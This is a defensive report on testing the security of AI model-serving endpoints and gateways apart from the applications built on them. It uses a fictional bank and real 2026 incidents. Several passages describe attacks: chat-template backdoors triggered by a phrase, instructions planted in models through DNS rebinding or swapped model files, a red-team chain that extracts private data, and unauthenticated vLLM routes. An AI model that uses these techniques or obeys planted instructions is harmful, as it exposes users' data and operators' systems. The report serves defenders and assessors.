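# Security assessment of AI model-serving endpoints, separate from the applications built on them

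## What a model-serving endpoint is and how a request passes through it

A model-serving endpoint is a network address that accepts requests for an AI model and returns the model's output. The serving layer is the software and machines behind that address that load the model and handle requests, from the proxy at the front to the GPUs that do the model's arithmetic. Chatbots, document tools and coding agents are products built on an endpoint, and their prompts, retrieval, tools, filters and user interfaces make up the application layer. A security assessment of the endpoint tests the serving layer for weaknesses directly, rather than through those products.

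Published descriptions separate model serving from applications at roughly the same point. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) divides a language-model deployment into inference engines that run the model, serving frameworks that host it and route requests, user-facing applications, and developer tools. Engines and serving frameworks belong to the serving layer. Google's *SAIF risk map components*, part of the company's Secure AI Framework, places "model serving" under infrastructure and lists the application separately. Most of the detail about how a request passes through the serving layer comes from vLLM, an open-source inference engine with unusually full public documentation. Competitors such as SGLang and TensorRT-LLM do the same job but work differently internally.

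### A bank with three applications

A fictitious bank makes the parts easier to place. It runs one open-weight model, meaning a model whose weights anyone may download, on two servers with four GPUs each. In front of them stands a gateway, a proxy that handles keys, routing, quotas and logs. Three applications call it:

- a chatbot that answers customers' questions
- a summariser for incoming documents, many of them scanned pages from people the bank has never met
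- a coding tool for the bank's own developers, which uses an adapter (a small set of extra weights, often of a type called LoRA, that changes the shared base model for one task)

Each application has its own gateway key and is a tenant, meaning a party that shares the endpoint with others. The chatbot's customers are also tenants, although all their requests reach the gateway under a single key.

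Each of the two servers holds a full copy of the model, split across its four GPUs. Under the counting rule in vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, this setup runs 13 processes: two API servers, two engine cores, eight GPU workers and a coordinator that balances load.

### Where the boundary runs

As a practical test, a component belongs to the serving layer if it still runs when the request comes from a different application or from a bare script with a valid key.

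If the chatbot screens messages for abusive content before it calls the model, that filter is part of the application, because the coding tool's requests never pass through it. If the same filter is moved into the gateway, it covers all three tenants and is part of the serving layer. It also has a new weakness there, because anyone who can reach the GPU servers without going through the gateway avoids it. Google's map groups input and output handling with the model as separate components, so the label "filter" doesn't show which layer a filter belongs to, and an assessor has to find out where the code runs.

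The chat template is part of the endpoint, but it is easy to mistake for part of the application because it looks like prompt-writing. It is a short piece of code that turns a list of messages into the single text the model reads. It usually ships in the model's own files, where the bank's application developers may never have seen it, and the server runs it on chat requests from every tenant. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes how someone who redistributes a model can alter the template so that it inserts instructions whenever a chosen phrase appears and otherwise behaves normally. The paper reports 3,130 distinct templates in April 2026 among more than 1.8 million files in GGUF, a common format for compressed models, on the hosting site Hugging Face. Nothing in that ecosystem guarantees that a template is the one its publisher wrote.

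Tool calling is split between the serving layer, which parses the calls, and the application, which carries them out. To look up an account balance, for example, the model emits text naming a function and its arguments, and a parser turns that text into structured data. In vLLM's *Tool Calling* documentation, the parser runs inside the engine, chosen by a start-up flag or loaded as a Python plugin, while the caller defines the tools and executes the calls. Both sides need to handle the arguments carefully, because in automatic mode they may violate the application's schema unless strict checking is set for the tool. NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing (Dynamo)* describes a serving framework that either parses the calls itself or leaves this to the engine behind it. Parsing stays in the serving layer either way, but an assessor would have to read different code.

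### From the gateway to the engine

A customer asks the chatbot why a card payment failed. The chatbot adds its standing instructions and some account data, then sends it all to the gateway, which checks the key, applies the quota, writes a log entry and forwards the request. Keys differ in what they permit. *Authentication*, a page in Mozilla.ai's gateway documentation, distinguishes a master key with full access, for administration and internal services, from virtual keys for outside applications and individual users. The bank has to trust the gateway a good deal because it holds credentials and handles every prompt in readable form.

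An outsider's control over the request at this point depends on how they reach the endpoint. A customer controls the wording of one message, while a developer with the coding tool's key can set every field of the request, including the length limit, the output schema, whether to return log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave its tokens), and the number of alternative answers. By default, vLLM allows up to 16,384 alternatives per request, but its *Security* page suggests capping this at 64 or 128 for public deployments.

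The API server parses the request, applies the template and splits the text into tokens, the word fragments the model processes. It also loads any media. When the summariser submits a scanned letter, the server decodes an image that a stranger made. If the request contains a link instead of a file, the server fetches the file, though the operator can restrict which domains it contacts. By default, vLLM limits downloads to 256 MB per item and audio decoding to ten minutes, because a small compressed file can expand into gigabytes of memory. Much of the conventional attack surface is in this stage, where ordinary parsing code handles outside data before any model runs.

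The API server then picks an engine core. According to Aleksa Gordic's *Inside vLLM*, a walkthrough of the code as of August 2025, it picks the engine with the lowest score, which is four times the number of waiting requests plus the number of running ones. If one of the bank's servers has two requests waiting and ten running, it scores 18. The other, with none waiting and 16 running, scores 16 and gets the customer's question. Outsiders can't choose the engine directly, but they can influence the choice by adding load.

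### Batches and the KV cache

A scheduler in the engine core decides which requests advance at each step. The default order is first come, first served, both in vLLM and in the system model of *BlockJack* (2026), a paper on attacks against KV-cache memory. A request begins with prefill, where the model processes the whole prompt, and then moves to decoding, where it produces one token after another. Each decoding step reads all the model's weights from GPU memory, so a GPU serving a single request would spend most of its time moving data. Batching processes several requests together, so that each read of the weights serves all of them. Continuous batching, the usual form, lets requests join and leave the batch between steps. The scheduler serves requests already in decoding first and fills the remaining room with new prompts. It can also split a long prompt into chunks to avoid delaying other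 requests. Callers choose how long their prompts are and when to send or cancel them, so they have some influence over the work that runs alongside their requests.

The KV cache spares the model from repeating itself. For every token it processes, the model computes intermediate results called keys and values, which it needs again for each later token, and the engine stores them in blocks of 16 tokens by default. A prompt of 17 tokens takes two blocks. Gordic gives the size of a block, for each layer of a standard model, as

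2 × 16 × (number of key-value heads) × (head size) × (bytes per number)

where the 2 stands for keys and values. With 80 layers, 8 heads of size 128 and 2-byte numbers, a block takes about 5.2 MB over the whole model, and a 10,000-token contract in the bank's summariser takes about 3.3 GB. Memory runs short quickly at that rate. When no blocks are free, the scheduler may make new requests wait, or evict a lower-priority request and recompute it later.

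Prefix caching lets the engine reuse work from earlier requests. If the chatbot opens every conversation with the same 1,500 tokens of instructions, the engine can reuse 93 full blocks, or 1,488 tokens, and process only the rest. The customer notices a shorter time to first token, the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of output. The engine finds reusable blocks by computing a hash, or short fingerprint, for each block. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the hash covers the preceding block's hash, the tokens in the current block, and extras such as the adapter's identifier, a hash of any image, and an optional "salt". Requests with different salts cannot share blocks. Without a salt, two customers or applications share stored blocks if their prompts begin identically and they use the same adapter.

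The GPU workers, one for each GPU, then run the model. They join all the requests in the batch into one long sequence and use position numbers and masks to make each request attend only to its own tokens. If a request calls for an adapter, the workers apply the adapter's extra weights to that request. The customer's question is therefore separated from a developer's code only by bookkeeping that tracks which blocks belong to which request, which mask applies and which adapter is active. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2026) states the property this bookkeeping must preserve, which is that an output should depend only on the request's own prompt and whatever sharing the operator has configured. The paper assumes an attacker who is an ordinary client sending valid requests. The vLLM project says that it offers no isolation between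 tenants on one server process and recommends a separate instance for each tenant where isolation matters. The bank has put three tenants on one instance to keep its GPUs busy.

At the end of each step, the model scores every possible next token and the engine samples one. If the caller requested a particular output format, a grammar rules out tokens that would break it. Third-party code compiles that grammar from a schema the caller wrote, so outsiders can send input to another parser. Many engines also use speculative decoding, in which a faster method proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass, so output can arrive in uneven bursts. The API server turns tokens back into text and streams it through the gateway to the chatbot. Encryption hides the words from someone watching the network, but the timing and size of the pieces may remain visible.

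### Start-up and control

Before the server can handle requests, it has to load a model. The bank downloaded the model's weights, tokenizer, configuration and chat template once from a public site into an internal model store, and the GPU servers load them from there. Red Hat documents a similar setup for its inference server, with a local model directory, downloads switched off, a custom chat template and a model split over two GPUs. Some models also come with their own Python code. The worker loads the weights, does a trial run to measure how much memory remains, and gives the remainder to the KV cache. It may also load compiled code left from an earlier run. vLLM reads its cache directories without checking their integrity, and some of the file formats in them can execute code, so anyone who can write to those directories may be able to run programs on the server. The model's publisher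 and anyone with write access to the store have some control over this process, but customers have none. Google's *SAIF Risk Map* places the risk of weight theft in storage and serving, and the risk of tampering with a deployed model in serving.

The control path carries everything that keeps the service running. On vLLM, the HTTP server that accepts prompts also has routes for checking health, reading load, pausing generation, aborting requests and replacing the model's weights. Its built-in key check does not cover some of these routes. API servers send cancellations and administrative commands to engine cores over the same sockets as ordinary requests. Traffic between the bank's two servers is insecure by default, and the documentation tells operators to put the machines on an isolated network. PyTorch, the library beneath vLLM, accepts such connections from anywhere and sends the messages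 unencrypted. The security of the control path therefore depends on outsiders being unable to reach the internal network, and an assessor should test early whether they can.

An organisation that rents its GPUs also faces a risk from whoever operates the machines. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected area whose memory even the operator should be unable to read. It can provide an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software it started with. This removes the need to trust the operator, but it doesn't protect against a bug in the inference engine, because the engine runs inside the protected area.

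### Kinds of assessment, and two meanings of "independent"

Several activities go by the name of security assessment, and buyers often confuse them.

- A vulnerability scan is an automated comparison of running software with lists of known flaws and bad settings. It can flag an outdated vLLM release on the bank's servers but is unlikely to find a bug that nobody has reported.
- In a penetration test, people try to break in within an agreed scope and period, and demonstrate how far each flaw takes them.
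- In a code review, specialists read source code and configuration. They can find faults that no test request happened to trigger.
- A red-team exercise starts from an adversary's goal, such as copying the weights out of the bank, and leaves the team free to choose a route within agreed limits. In AI the term more often means prompting a model into harmful answers, which barely touches the serving layer.
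- An audit measures a system against written criteria and records a finding for each. Security firms also use the word for a code review combined with testing.

AI red teaming and conventional security testing work better together. In its *AI security testing* guidance, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards, recommends combining them.

"Independent" is also ambiguous. An assessment is independent of the application when the assessors send their own requests to the gateway and the engine, and independent of the operator when the assessors come from outside. It can have either kind of independence without the other. For example, the bank's own security staff could spend a month testing the engine core without opening the chatbot, while a consultancy with no ties to the bank could spend that time trying to trick the chatbot and reach the engine only through requests the chatbot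 composed.

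## Why testing the application does not test the serving layer

A consultancy that spends a month testing a bank's chatbot will learn much more about the chatbot than about the GPU servers behind it. This happens for four separate reasons. Not all of them apply to every deployment, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Direct requests skip the application's defences

If testing a bank's chatbot through its chat window finds no problems, that is mainly evidence that the application's controls work, because every request the tester sends has passed them. The application requires customers to log in, limits the length of their messages, and screens each message before adding the chatbot's standing instructions. Someone who holds the chatbot's gateway key, or who can reach a GPU server over the network, bypasses all of these steps. They can leave out the standing instructions,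 send media that the chatbot would refuse, and set request fields that it never uses.

Attackers do get hold of keys. Google's incident responders at Mandiant have handled several cases in 2026 of "LLMjacking", the hijacking of a company's paid access to language models. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that fraudulent charges in some cases passed $100,000 in a day, and that at some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. These thieves mostly want free use of a model and don't need to break the engine, so the cases show that outsiders send requests straight to model endpoints, but not that they exploit flaws there. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) comes closer to showing such exploitation. It describes attacks that Microsoft observed on exposed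 AI systems, including exploitation of the LiteLLM gateway, theft of credentials and cryptomining.

On 30 July 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published the notice *SGLang contains six different vulnerabilities including RCE, data exfiltration, and credential disclosure*. SGLang is an inference engine, and attackers can exploit most of the flaws without logging in. The maintainers had released no patches by that date, and CERT/CC had tried to coordinate with them without success. CERT/CC mainly advised keeping the engine's interfaces off untrusted networks.

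This first argument is much weaker for an operator who already ensures that only the gateway can reach the GPU servers and that the keys are safe. But a private address offers less protection than it seems to. *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a model server on a user's own Windows machine that required no credentials. A malicious web page could reach the server through DNS rebinding, which makes the visitor's browser treat a local address as part of the attacker's site, and could then plant lasting instructions for the model. Someone testing the product through its normal interface would have no reason to try that route.

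### One endpoint serves many applications

The bank could test all three of its applications every year and still leave much of the endpoint untested, because the tests cover only what the applications send. The chatbot sends text with default settings. The summariser adds scanned images, and the coding tool adds an adapter and output schemas. If none of them sends audio or requests log-probabilities, the testers won't either, although the server may accept both kinds of request from anyone with a key.

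A flaw in a shared model server can affect every application that uses it, even if only one application can trigger it. Suppose the server's image decoder has a bug that lets a crafted image run code. Only the summariser sends images, but the code would run on a machine that also handles customers' conversations and the developers' source code. Even repeated tests of the chatbot would not find the bug.

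A breach at a shared inference provider can spread to its customers. Fireworks AI, which has more than 10,000 customers, found on 6 October 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, stored secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). Three customers, Uber, Notion and the coding-tool maker Cursor, each traced an incident of their own to Fireworks. According to state filings so far, the hackers took the licence details of nearly 7,900 Uber drivers (Stan, 2026, *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*).

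The Fireworks case is limited evidence for testing inference engines, because a test of the engine alone would probably not have prevented it. The intruder used valid credentials, and no public account mentions an engine flaw. David also points out that none of the companies' statements confirm that a single intrusion led to all three incidents. The case does show how concentrated the risk is, which is a reason to examine the shared layer carefully.

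This second argument also does not apply when an endpoint serves only one application. Even with several, a test of one application can find a shared flaw, and fixing it protects them all. The case for a separate test is therefore partly about efficiency, because one test of the endpoint covers what the application tests would cover piecemeal, as well as features that no application uses.

### Some failures need several clients at once

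An engine keeps tenants apart by bookkeeping, and some bookkeeping errors appear only when requests compete. Zhao and colleagues looked for these errors by fuzzing, which means automatically generating and varying many inputs and watching for failures. A tester with one chat window is unlikely to encounter such errors, as a rough calculation for the bank shows.

Suppose each server has 150 GB left for the KV cache after loading the model. A 10,000-token contract takes up about 3.3 GB, so the scheduler would not have to evict a request until about 45 contracts were in progress at the same time. A single chatbot conversation of 5,000 tokens takes up about 1.6 GB, or roughly 1% of the space. A tester could therefore chat for a month on an otherwise idle test server without running the eviction code.

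Many companies run load tests, which create the simultaneous traffic needed to trigger this fault. But these tests usually measure speed and error rates, so a fast, well-formed answer containing another customer's sentence would pass. The fault would also be hard to recognise through the chatbot because the model words its answers differently each time. A tester with direct access can switch off random sampling, send the same request when the server is quiet and when it is under load, and compare the answers. The tester can then investigate any differences, though some will be harmless because the arithmetic can vary slightly with batch size.

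This argument is based more on how serving engines work and on experiments than on known breaches. It matters most when strangers share a server, and very little when one person runs a model on one machine.

### Different owners patch and log the two layers

At the bank, one team maintains the chatbot and another maintains the GPU servers. If the chatbot team commissions a test, the report goes to people who can't upgrade the engine and may not have access to its logs. The separation is greater when another company maintains the servers.

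Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to serve open-weight models inside its product and to classify chats for a feature called Insights. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks told Notion on 2 November that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that customer data might also be involved. On 8 November, it confirmed the final dataset, which contained customers' chat transcripts, and Notion contacted the affected customers the next day. Notion called the incident "not a breach of our systems", which may well be accurate, but its customers' chats were still exposed, and Notion depended on Fireworks to find out which ones.

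Uber also learned of its own case from the supplier. The attacker used the supplier's credentials on 7 October, but Uber's alerts did not fire, and it heard about the attack two days later. Cursor, by contrast, says in *An update on our recent security incident*, dated 13 November 2026, that its own monitoring detected the unauthorised activity. An application's owner can therefore sometimes detect an attack on a supplier, provided the attacker eventually touches something the owner monitors.

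Much of the remedy is organisational, because somebody has to own the serving layer, keep a list of the keys and data it holds, and receive the findings when it is tested. A customer who rents inference can usually ask the provider for evidence that this is done, but can't produce that evidence by testing its own product.

### The NEAR AI incident of 8 November 2026

NEAR AI sells access to open models that run inside trusted execution environments (enclaves). Its confidential mode is meant to keep requests private even from the company. On 8 November 2026, an attacker got past that protection through SGLang, the inference engine on its servers. NEAR AI published its *Security Incident Report* (2026) the next day.

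The attacker got into one inference server through a remote code execution flaw, which lets an outsider run programs on a server over the network. From there, they reached the company's wider infrastructure, including an internal system behind Private Chat, a product NEAR AI had already deprecated. They downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users, along with plan and balance information for some accounts. They also reached 18 AI agents on an older deployment outside the enclave and took chat histories, settings and logs. Two cloud customers had API keys exposed in logs. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had accessed stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files.

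The attacker could also have watched requests as the compromised server processed them that day, including requests in confidential mode. SGLang ran inside the enclave, so the attacker's code would have run there too. Attestation would not have revealed the problem, because the flawed engine was the software that was supposed to start.

NEAR AI revoked all active sessions and administrator credentials, replaced the agents' tokens, took Private Chat offline and installed a fix on all its inference servers. It reported the flaw to the SGLang project. The company said it now treats the inference software and surrounding services "with the same rigor as the enclave itself" in its security analysis.

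The "now" suggests that they had received less scrutiny before. But NEAR AI did not say what earlier testing had been done, who did it, or whether any of it covered SGLang. We therefore can't conclude from the incident that application tests had passed and given false comfort, or that a separate assessment would have caught the flaw. If nobody had reported the flaw before, a scan for outdated versions would have missed it, and a careful code review might have too. NEAR AI also did not say whether the attacker sent requests to SGLang directly or through one of the company's products.

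The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) noted that, as of 10 November, NEAR AI had not given a CVE number (the public identifier for a known flaw) for the exploited flaw, named the affected versions, or said whether the SGLang project had released a fix. Nothing published connects the flaw to the six in CERT/CC's notice. An operator running SGLang can't tell from this information whether its own version is safe.

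The incident is good evidence for part of the argument that the serving layer needs its own tests, because a single flaw in the engine defeated a privacy guarantee that applications on that server relied on. Brave, the browser maker, had said in October that its Leo assistant ran chats with one model in an enclave operated by NEAR AI. The Hacker News found no statement on whether the affected server had handled any of those chats, and testing Leo more thoroughly would not settle the question. But the confirmed thefts of account and agent data came from a deprecated product and an old deployment, which a test of the engine alone would not reach.

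### The case for testing everything together

Attackers ignore the boundaries between layers, and some practitioners conclude that testers should too. OWASP recommends combining AI red teaming with conventional testing and calls an integrated view "more effective than either alone". Its advice is about agents, and its example is a tool server that may have ordinary web flaws and also be open to manipulation through the model.

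The same OWASP page also calls for isolated tests, in which testers send crafted tool calls straight to the gateway or access control, bypassing the model, and query a retrieval index directly with different users' credentials. If the index returns a document that the user has no right to see, the test has failed, even if the model then does not use the document. A well-behaved model can hide a broken control, and the same reasoning supports testing an inference engine without the application in front of it.

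*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) makes a fuller case for testing the system as a whole. It draws on more than 80 operations, covering over 100 products, that Microsoft's red team had carried out by October 2024, and concludes that attacks on end-to-end systems often work best. In one operation, the team used prompts in a less common language to discover a product's internal functions, planted instructions that made the product write a script calling those functions, and then ran the script to extract private user data. Each step depended on the one before, so testing any single component would have revealed only part of the attack.

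In another of the team's cases, a video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media library. The old version allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chooses, often one inside the server's own network. A crafted video file could give an outsider access to internal resources and higher privileges. The product's engineers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access.

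This example supports both sides. The testers found the flaw by examining an application, so application tests can reach the underlying software. But they began by scanning the services that the application used, which goes beyond interacting with the application itself. The flaw was unrelated to the model, and listing the media libraries on the server and checking them against known flaws would probably have revealed it sooner.

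Microsoft's experience also applies only partly to other cases. Bullwinkel and colleagues mostly warn against testing a model without the filters, databases and cloud resources around it. They count the infrastructure that hosts a model as part of the system, so a separate test of the serving layer is consistent with their advice. They do not compare how many flaws each kind of test finds for the same effort. Microsoft's team was also testing its own company's products, so it could often follow an attack from the user's screen to the server, which Notion's testers could not have done at Fireworks.

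The attack on Cursor is a better reason to test across boundaries. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket of recorded coding sessions. An attacker obtained the key through Fireworks and copied the recordings, a few of which still contained credentials. The attacker used those credentials to enter several of Cursor's internal tools, found another credential there, and used it to place a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache behind Cursor's extension marketplace. The copy stayed there for about 11 hours and may have reached up to 5,000 users. The attack did not expose live inference requests. Separate tests of the engine and the editor would have been correct to find no flaws in either, but would not have stopped this attack.

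### A chain that needs both tests

In a simpler example, the bank's summariser receives some documents that contain web links to images instead of the images themselves, and it passes these links to the endpoint.

A tester who examines only the summariser finds that it forwards links from strangers, but calls this a minor issue because the summariser never opens them. A second tester, who examines only the serving layer, finds that the API server will fetch any address it receives. This looks minor too, since only three internal applications hold keys. Both judgements are reasonable given what each tester knows. Together, though, the findings mean that a stranger who posts a document to the bank can choose an address for a GPU server to fetch from inside the bank's network. Some of what the server fetches might come back in the summary or in an error message.

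The serving-layer part of this attack is realistic. CERT/CC's notice includes a flaw in SGLang, which doesn't properly check image links and can therefore expose internal services and local files. To stop the attack, the bank could limit the server to a short list of permitted domains and block other outgoing connections from the GPU machines. It could also have the summariser drop links, but that alone would protect only the summariser and leave the next application that forwards links exposed.

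A combined test finds the chain by tracing one harmless document through both the application and the serving layer. The document contains a link to an address the testers control, and someone watches the GPU server's outgoing traffic for a request to that address. The testers need to know in advance that the server follows links, or they may not think to include one.

### When to separate and when to combine

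The right choice depends mostly on who owns the endpoint and how many applications use it.

| Situation | Suitable test | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A provider serving many customers, such as NEAR AI or Fireworks | Separate, extended to the internal systems that the servers can reach | The provider can't predict what customers' applications will send, so it has to test whatever the endpoint accepts |
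| One endpoint shared by several applications, as at the bank | Both | The separate test covers the shared machinery; a shorter combined test follows for each application that handles outsiders' data |
| One application on its own endpoint, with one team running both | Combined | One test can be enough if the plan reserves time for direct requests and for many requests at once |
| A company renting inference from a provider | Combined on its own side, plus evidence of the provider's separate test | The company usually has no permission to attack the provider's servers |

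Where both tests are worth doing, the separate test of the endpoint should usually come first. The team running the combined test can use its results to see what the server does with each kind of input, then work out which inputs an outsider can influence. An engine upgrade is a reason to retest the endpoint, and a new feature that accepts links or files is a reason to repeat the combined test for that application.

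If the bank could afford to test only one of the two this year, the endpoint would probably be the better choice, since any repair there protects three applications. If the chatbot gained the power to move customers' money, the application would need testing first, because a persuasive message could then do serious harm even if every part of the serving layer worked as intended.

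## Exposed ports, unprotected routes and gateways

An assessor may find flaws in the bank's serving layer that an attacker can exploit without crafted input, because the service responds to anyone who can connect to it. Each GPU server runs several services, and the access key that protects chat requests doesn't cover all of them.

### What a serving host listens on

A program accepts network connections on a numbered port, either from its own machine only or from other machines too. The gateway sends prompts to the inference API, a web service on the bank's GPU servers. This API shares its port with the administration and health routes, which are separate paths at the same address. vLLM builds the service with FastAPI, a Python web framework that can generate a documentation page listing the available routes. The page is convenient for developers, but it could also help an attacker decide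 what to try next.

Other ports carry traffic between the engine's own processes. vLLM's documented default addresses for coordinating servers and transferring KV-cache contents work only within one machine, so the bank has to open these ports to a network to link its two servers. PyTorch, however, can by default open a coordination service that listens on every network interface, even when vLLM runs on a single host. Flaws in how software handles messages on internal ports like these can let an outsider run code.

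Operators can also open a port for gRPC, a protocol for calling functions on another machine. The port has no authentication or encryption. According to the documentation for an earlier release of vLLM, callers could use the port only to generate text. In the current version, they can also pause generation, put the engine to sleep and start weight updates that the operator has configured. An operator who opened the port under the earlier release and then upgraded may be exposing more than they intended.

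### What vLLM's key leaves open

When an operator sets an access key, vLLM demands it on paths that begin with `/v1`, `/v2` or `/inference`. These include the usual routes for chat, embeddings and transcription. Someone who tests the setup by sending a chat request without the key will get a refusal, and may wrongly conclude that the server is closed. vLLM lists the routes that stay open:

| Kind of route | When it is available | What a stranger could do |
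| --- | --- | --- |
| Inference under other paths, such as `/invocations`, `/classify` and `/rerank` | Without any special setting, if the model supports the task | Run the model without a key |
| Operational control | When the model generates text | Pause the service, cancel other people's requests, trigger scaling or update the weights |
| Health, version, load and tokenizing | Without any special setting | Learn which release is running and how busy it is |
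| Tokenizer information | Only with a start-up flag | Read the chat template, which may contain private instructions |
| Development | Only in development mode | Read the server's configuration, clear caches, put the engine to sleep or call its internal functions |
| Profiling | Only when the operator enables it | Start and stop performance recording |

The `/invocations` route exists for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker service. It leads to the same functions as the protected routes but is not itself protected, so anyone who can reach it can use the model as fully as an authorized user.

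The documentation lists `/inference/v1/generate` both among the routes that need the key and among those an attacker could use without credentials. An assessor should test the deployed version by sending this route a request without the key.

The key also doesn't separate administrators from ordinary callers. If the operator has enabled loading adapters at run time, anyone who can use the key to chat can also use it to load or remove an adapter. At the bank, only the gateway should hold the engine's key. But if the gateway forwards every path it receives, anyone with the chatbot's key could remove the coding tool's adapter.

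Plugins can add further routes. vLLM loads these plugins only if the operator names them, but it doesn't check whether a plugin's route conflicts with an existing one. A faulty or malicious plugin can therefore take over a core route. Any plugin route outside the protected paths is also open unless the plugin checks credentials itself.

### How many endpoints are exposed

Published counts of AI services reachable from the internet range from about 10,600 to more than 320,000. Hou and colleagues produced the largest in April 2025, and that August Liu, Hu and colleagues ran an automated testing tool called LENS, described in *Exploring and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities in Self-Hosted LLM Services* (2026). *Silent Brothers*, by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, covers only Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware. Censys, which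 scans the internet, worked on that study, but its own *Ollama Drama* gives a much smaller count. The most recent figure, reported in September in Paganini's *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (2026), comes from Mysterium VPN, which sells virtual private networks and therefore has a commercial interest in reports of exposure.

| Source | How and when | What it counted | What it treated as open |
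| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hou and colleagues | FOFA, a search engine for internet services, up to 20 April 2025; default ports, page titles and headers | 320,102 services from 15 frameworks | A response without credentials, tested on samples: 80% for Ollama, 2.8% for vLLM |
| Liu and colleagues | FOFA, August 2025, with at most 9,999 results per platform | 71,249 targets on 16 platforms, before removing dead and duplicate entries | A usable reply without credentials: 75% of the targets that responded |
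| SentinelLABS | Repeated scans with Censys over 293 days in 2025 | 175,108 Ollama hosts | Being reachable from the internet |
| Censys | Scan of all 65,535 ports | About 10,600 Ollama hosts | An answer to at least one of two test prompts: about 1,500 hosts |
| Paganini, on Mysterium VPN | Published 11 September 2026 | 36,769 AI endpoints | No HTTP authentication gate: 98% |

These totals differ partly because they cover different things. Of the 320,102 services Hou and colleagues counted, about 172,000 are inference engines or serving frameworks, and most of the rest are chat interfaces and programming notebooks. Their count includes 6,206 services under a single domain name, on just two IP addresses. Liu and colleagues merged entries that shared an address and a platform, so they would have counted far fewer than 6,206 services under that domain.

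Host counts also depend on the period they cover. SentinelLABS counted every host it saw over 293 days, and 36% of them appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the activity. Search engines also keep listing services after they disappear. When Liu and colleagues checked 9,999 Ollama entries from FOFA, only 1,959 still responded. A search limited to Ollama's default port, however, would undercount hosts, because Censys found more than a quarter of its Ollama hosts on other ports.

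The 75% in the LENS study is easy to misread because the criteria count even a reachable sign-in page as exploitable. By the study's counts, about 41% of live targets gave a usable reply without credentials, and nine-tenths of those were running one of two application platforms, Open WebUI or Dify. The researchers also tried to enter Open WebUI without logging in and succeeded on 35 of 4,448 targets (0.8%). Among the programs that serve models, mainly Ollama and llama.cpp, 511 of 2,465 live targets (about 21%) gave a usable reply.

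Mysterium VPN's 2% figure covers only services with an HTTP authentication gate. The other 98% weren't necessarily open to use, because a server might show its home page to anyone but still require a key for each model request.

There is little evidence on vLLM. Hou and colleagues got responses from 10 of 362 sampled servers, and Liu and colleagues got none from the six servers that remained after filtering. Hou and colleagues tested functions such as text generation and embeddings rather than the control routes, so their low figure is not evidence that operators had closed those routes.

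### Why an open port is not a compromise

An open port means that a program accepts connections, but the program may require a login or have no model loaded. Only about 14% of the hosts in Censys's count answered a test prompt. Some exposed services are decoys. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a 90-day operation in which the security company Wiz ran imitation AI services to attract attackers. None of the five counts shows how many of these servers attackers had broken into.

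Liu and colleagues found that on 417 of 430 responsive Ollama servers, an outsider could replace a model with one of the same name that carried hidden instructions. Users would have little reason to notice the change.

SentinelLABS also reports that 48% of the hosts it studied advertised tool calling, and it considers combining tools with open access the most severe risk. The percentage is based on the capabilities that hosts list when queried. An application has to carry out the calls, so a stranger could probably trigger real actions on fewer hosts.

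Although Hou and colleagues describe Ollama's interface as public by default, SentinelLABS says that it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on until someone changes one setting. Many of these exposures are therefore configuration choices, which upgrading the software would not undo.

These internet scans would not count the bank's GPU servers if they were on a private network, but the servers' control routes could still be open to every employee's laptop.

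### Gateways as a control and a target

A gateway can provide much of the protection that vLLM's API key lacks by giving each application its own identity, blocking administrative routes and limiting spending. But it also holds the credentials for every model provider it uses and can reach every endpoint behind it, so an attacker who takes over the gateway gains both.

LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, had several security flaws in 2026. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three, CVE-2026-47101, CVE-2026-47102 and CVE-2026-40217, that let regular users become full administrators. A regular user may call models and manage their own keys, while a full administrator bypasses the checks on which routes a caller may use.

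The security company Check Point found two more flaws that anyone with an account could exploit. According to *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026), a missing permission check let users change the gateway's running configuration and potentially run code (CVE-2026-35029). The other let them redirect the gateway's outgoing requests, which exposed provider keys (CVE-2026-59823). LiteLLM 1.83.9 and later fix both.

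Shriki (2026) reports in *Off Guard* that Wiz scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the internet and found that 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no authentication, so an attacker didn't need an account. Wiz also found that a route for connecting models to tools could accept an invented token as valid (CVE-2026-59822). A second flaw let a logged-in user run code with full control of the host through a feature for writing custom filters (CVE-2026-59821). Upgrading can fix flaws like these, but an operator who kept the default key also has to change it.

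A newer flaw, CVE-2026-145672, lets an outsider read files from the gateway without logging in. OffSeq, a threat-intelligence company, rates it critical in a listing published on 6 December 2026. The fixes are in versions 1.103.10, 1.104.8, 1.105.6 and 1.106.5, depending on the release series. A gateway that the bank upgraded to 1.83.9 after Check Point's warning would therefore still be vulnerable.

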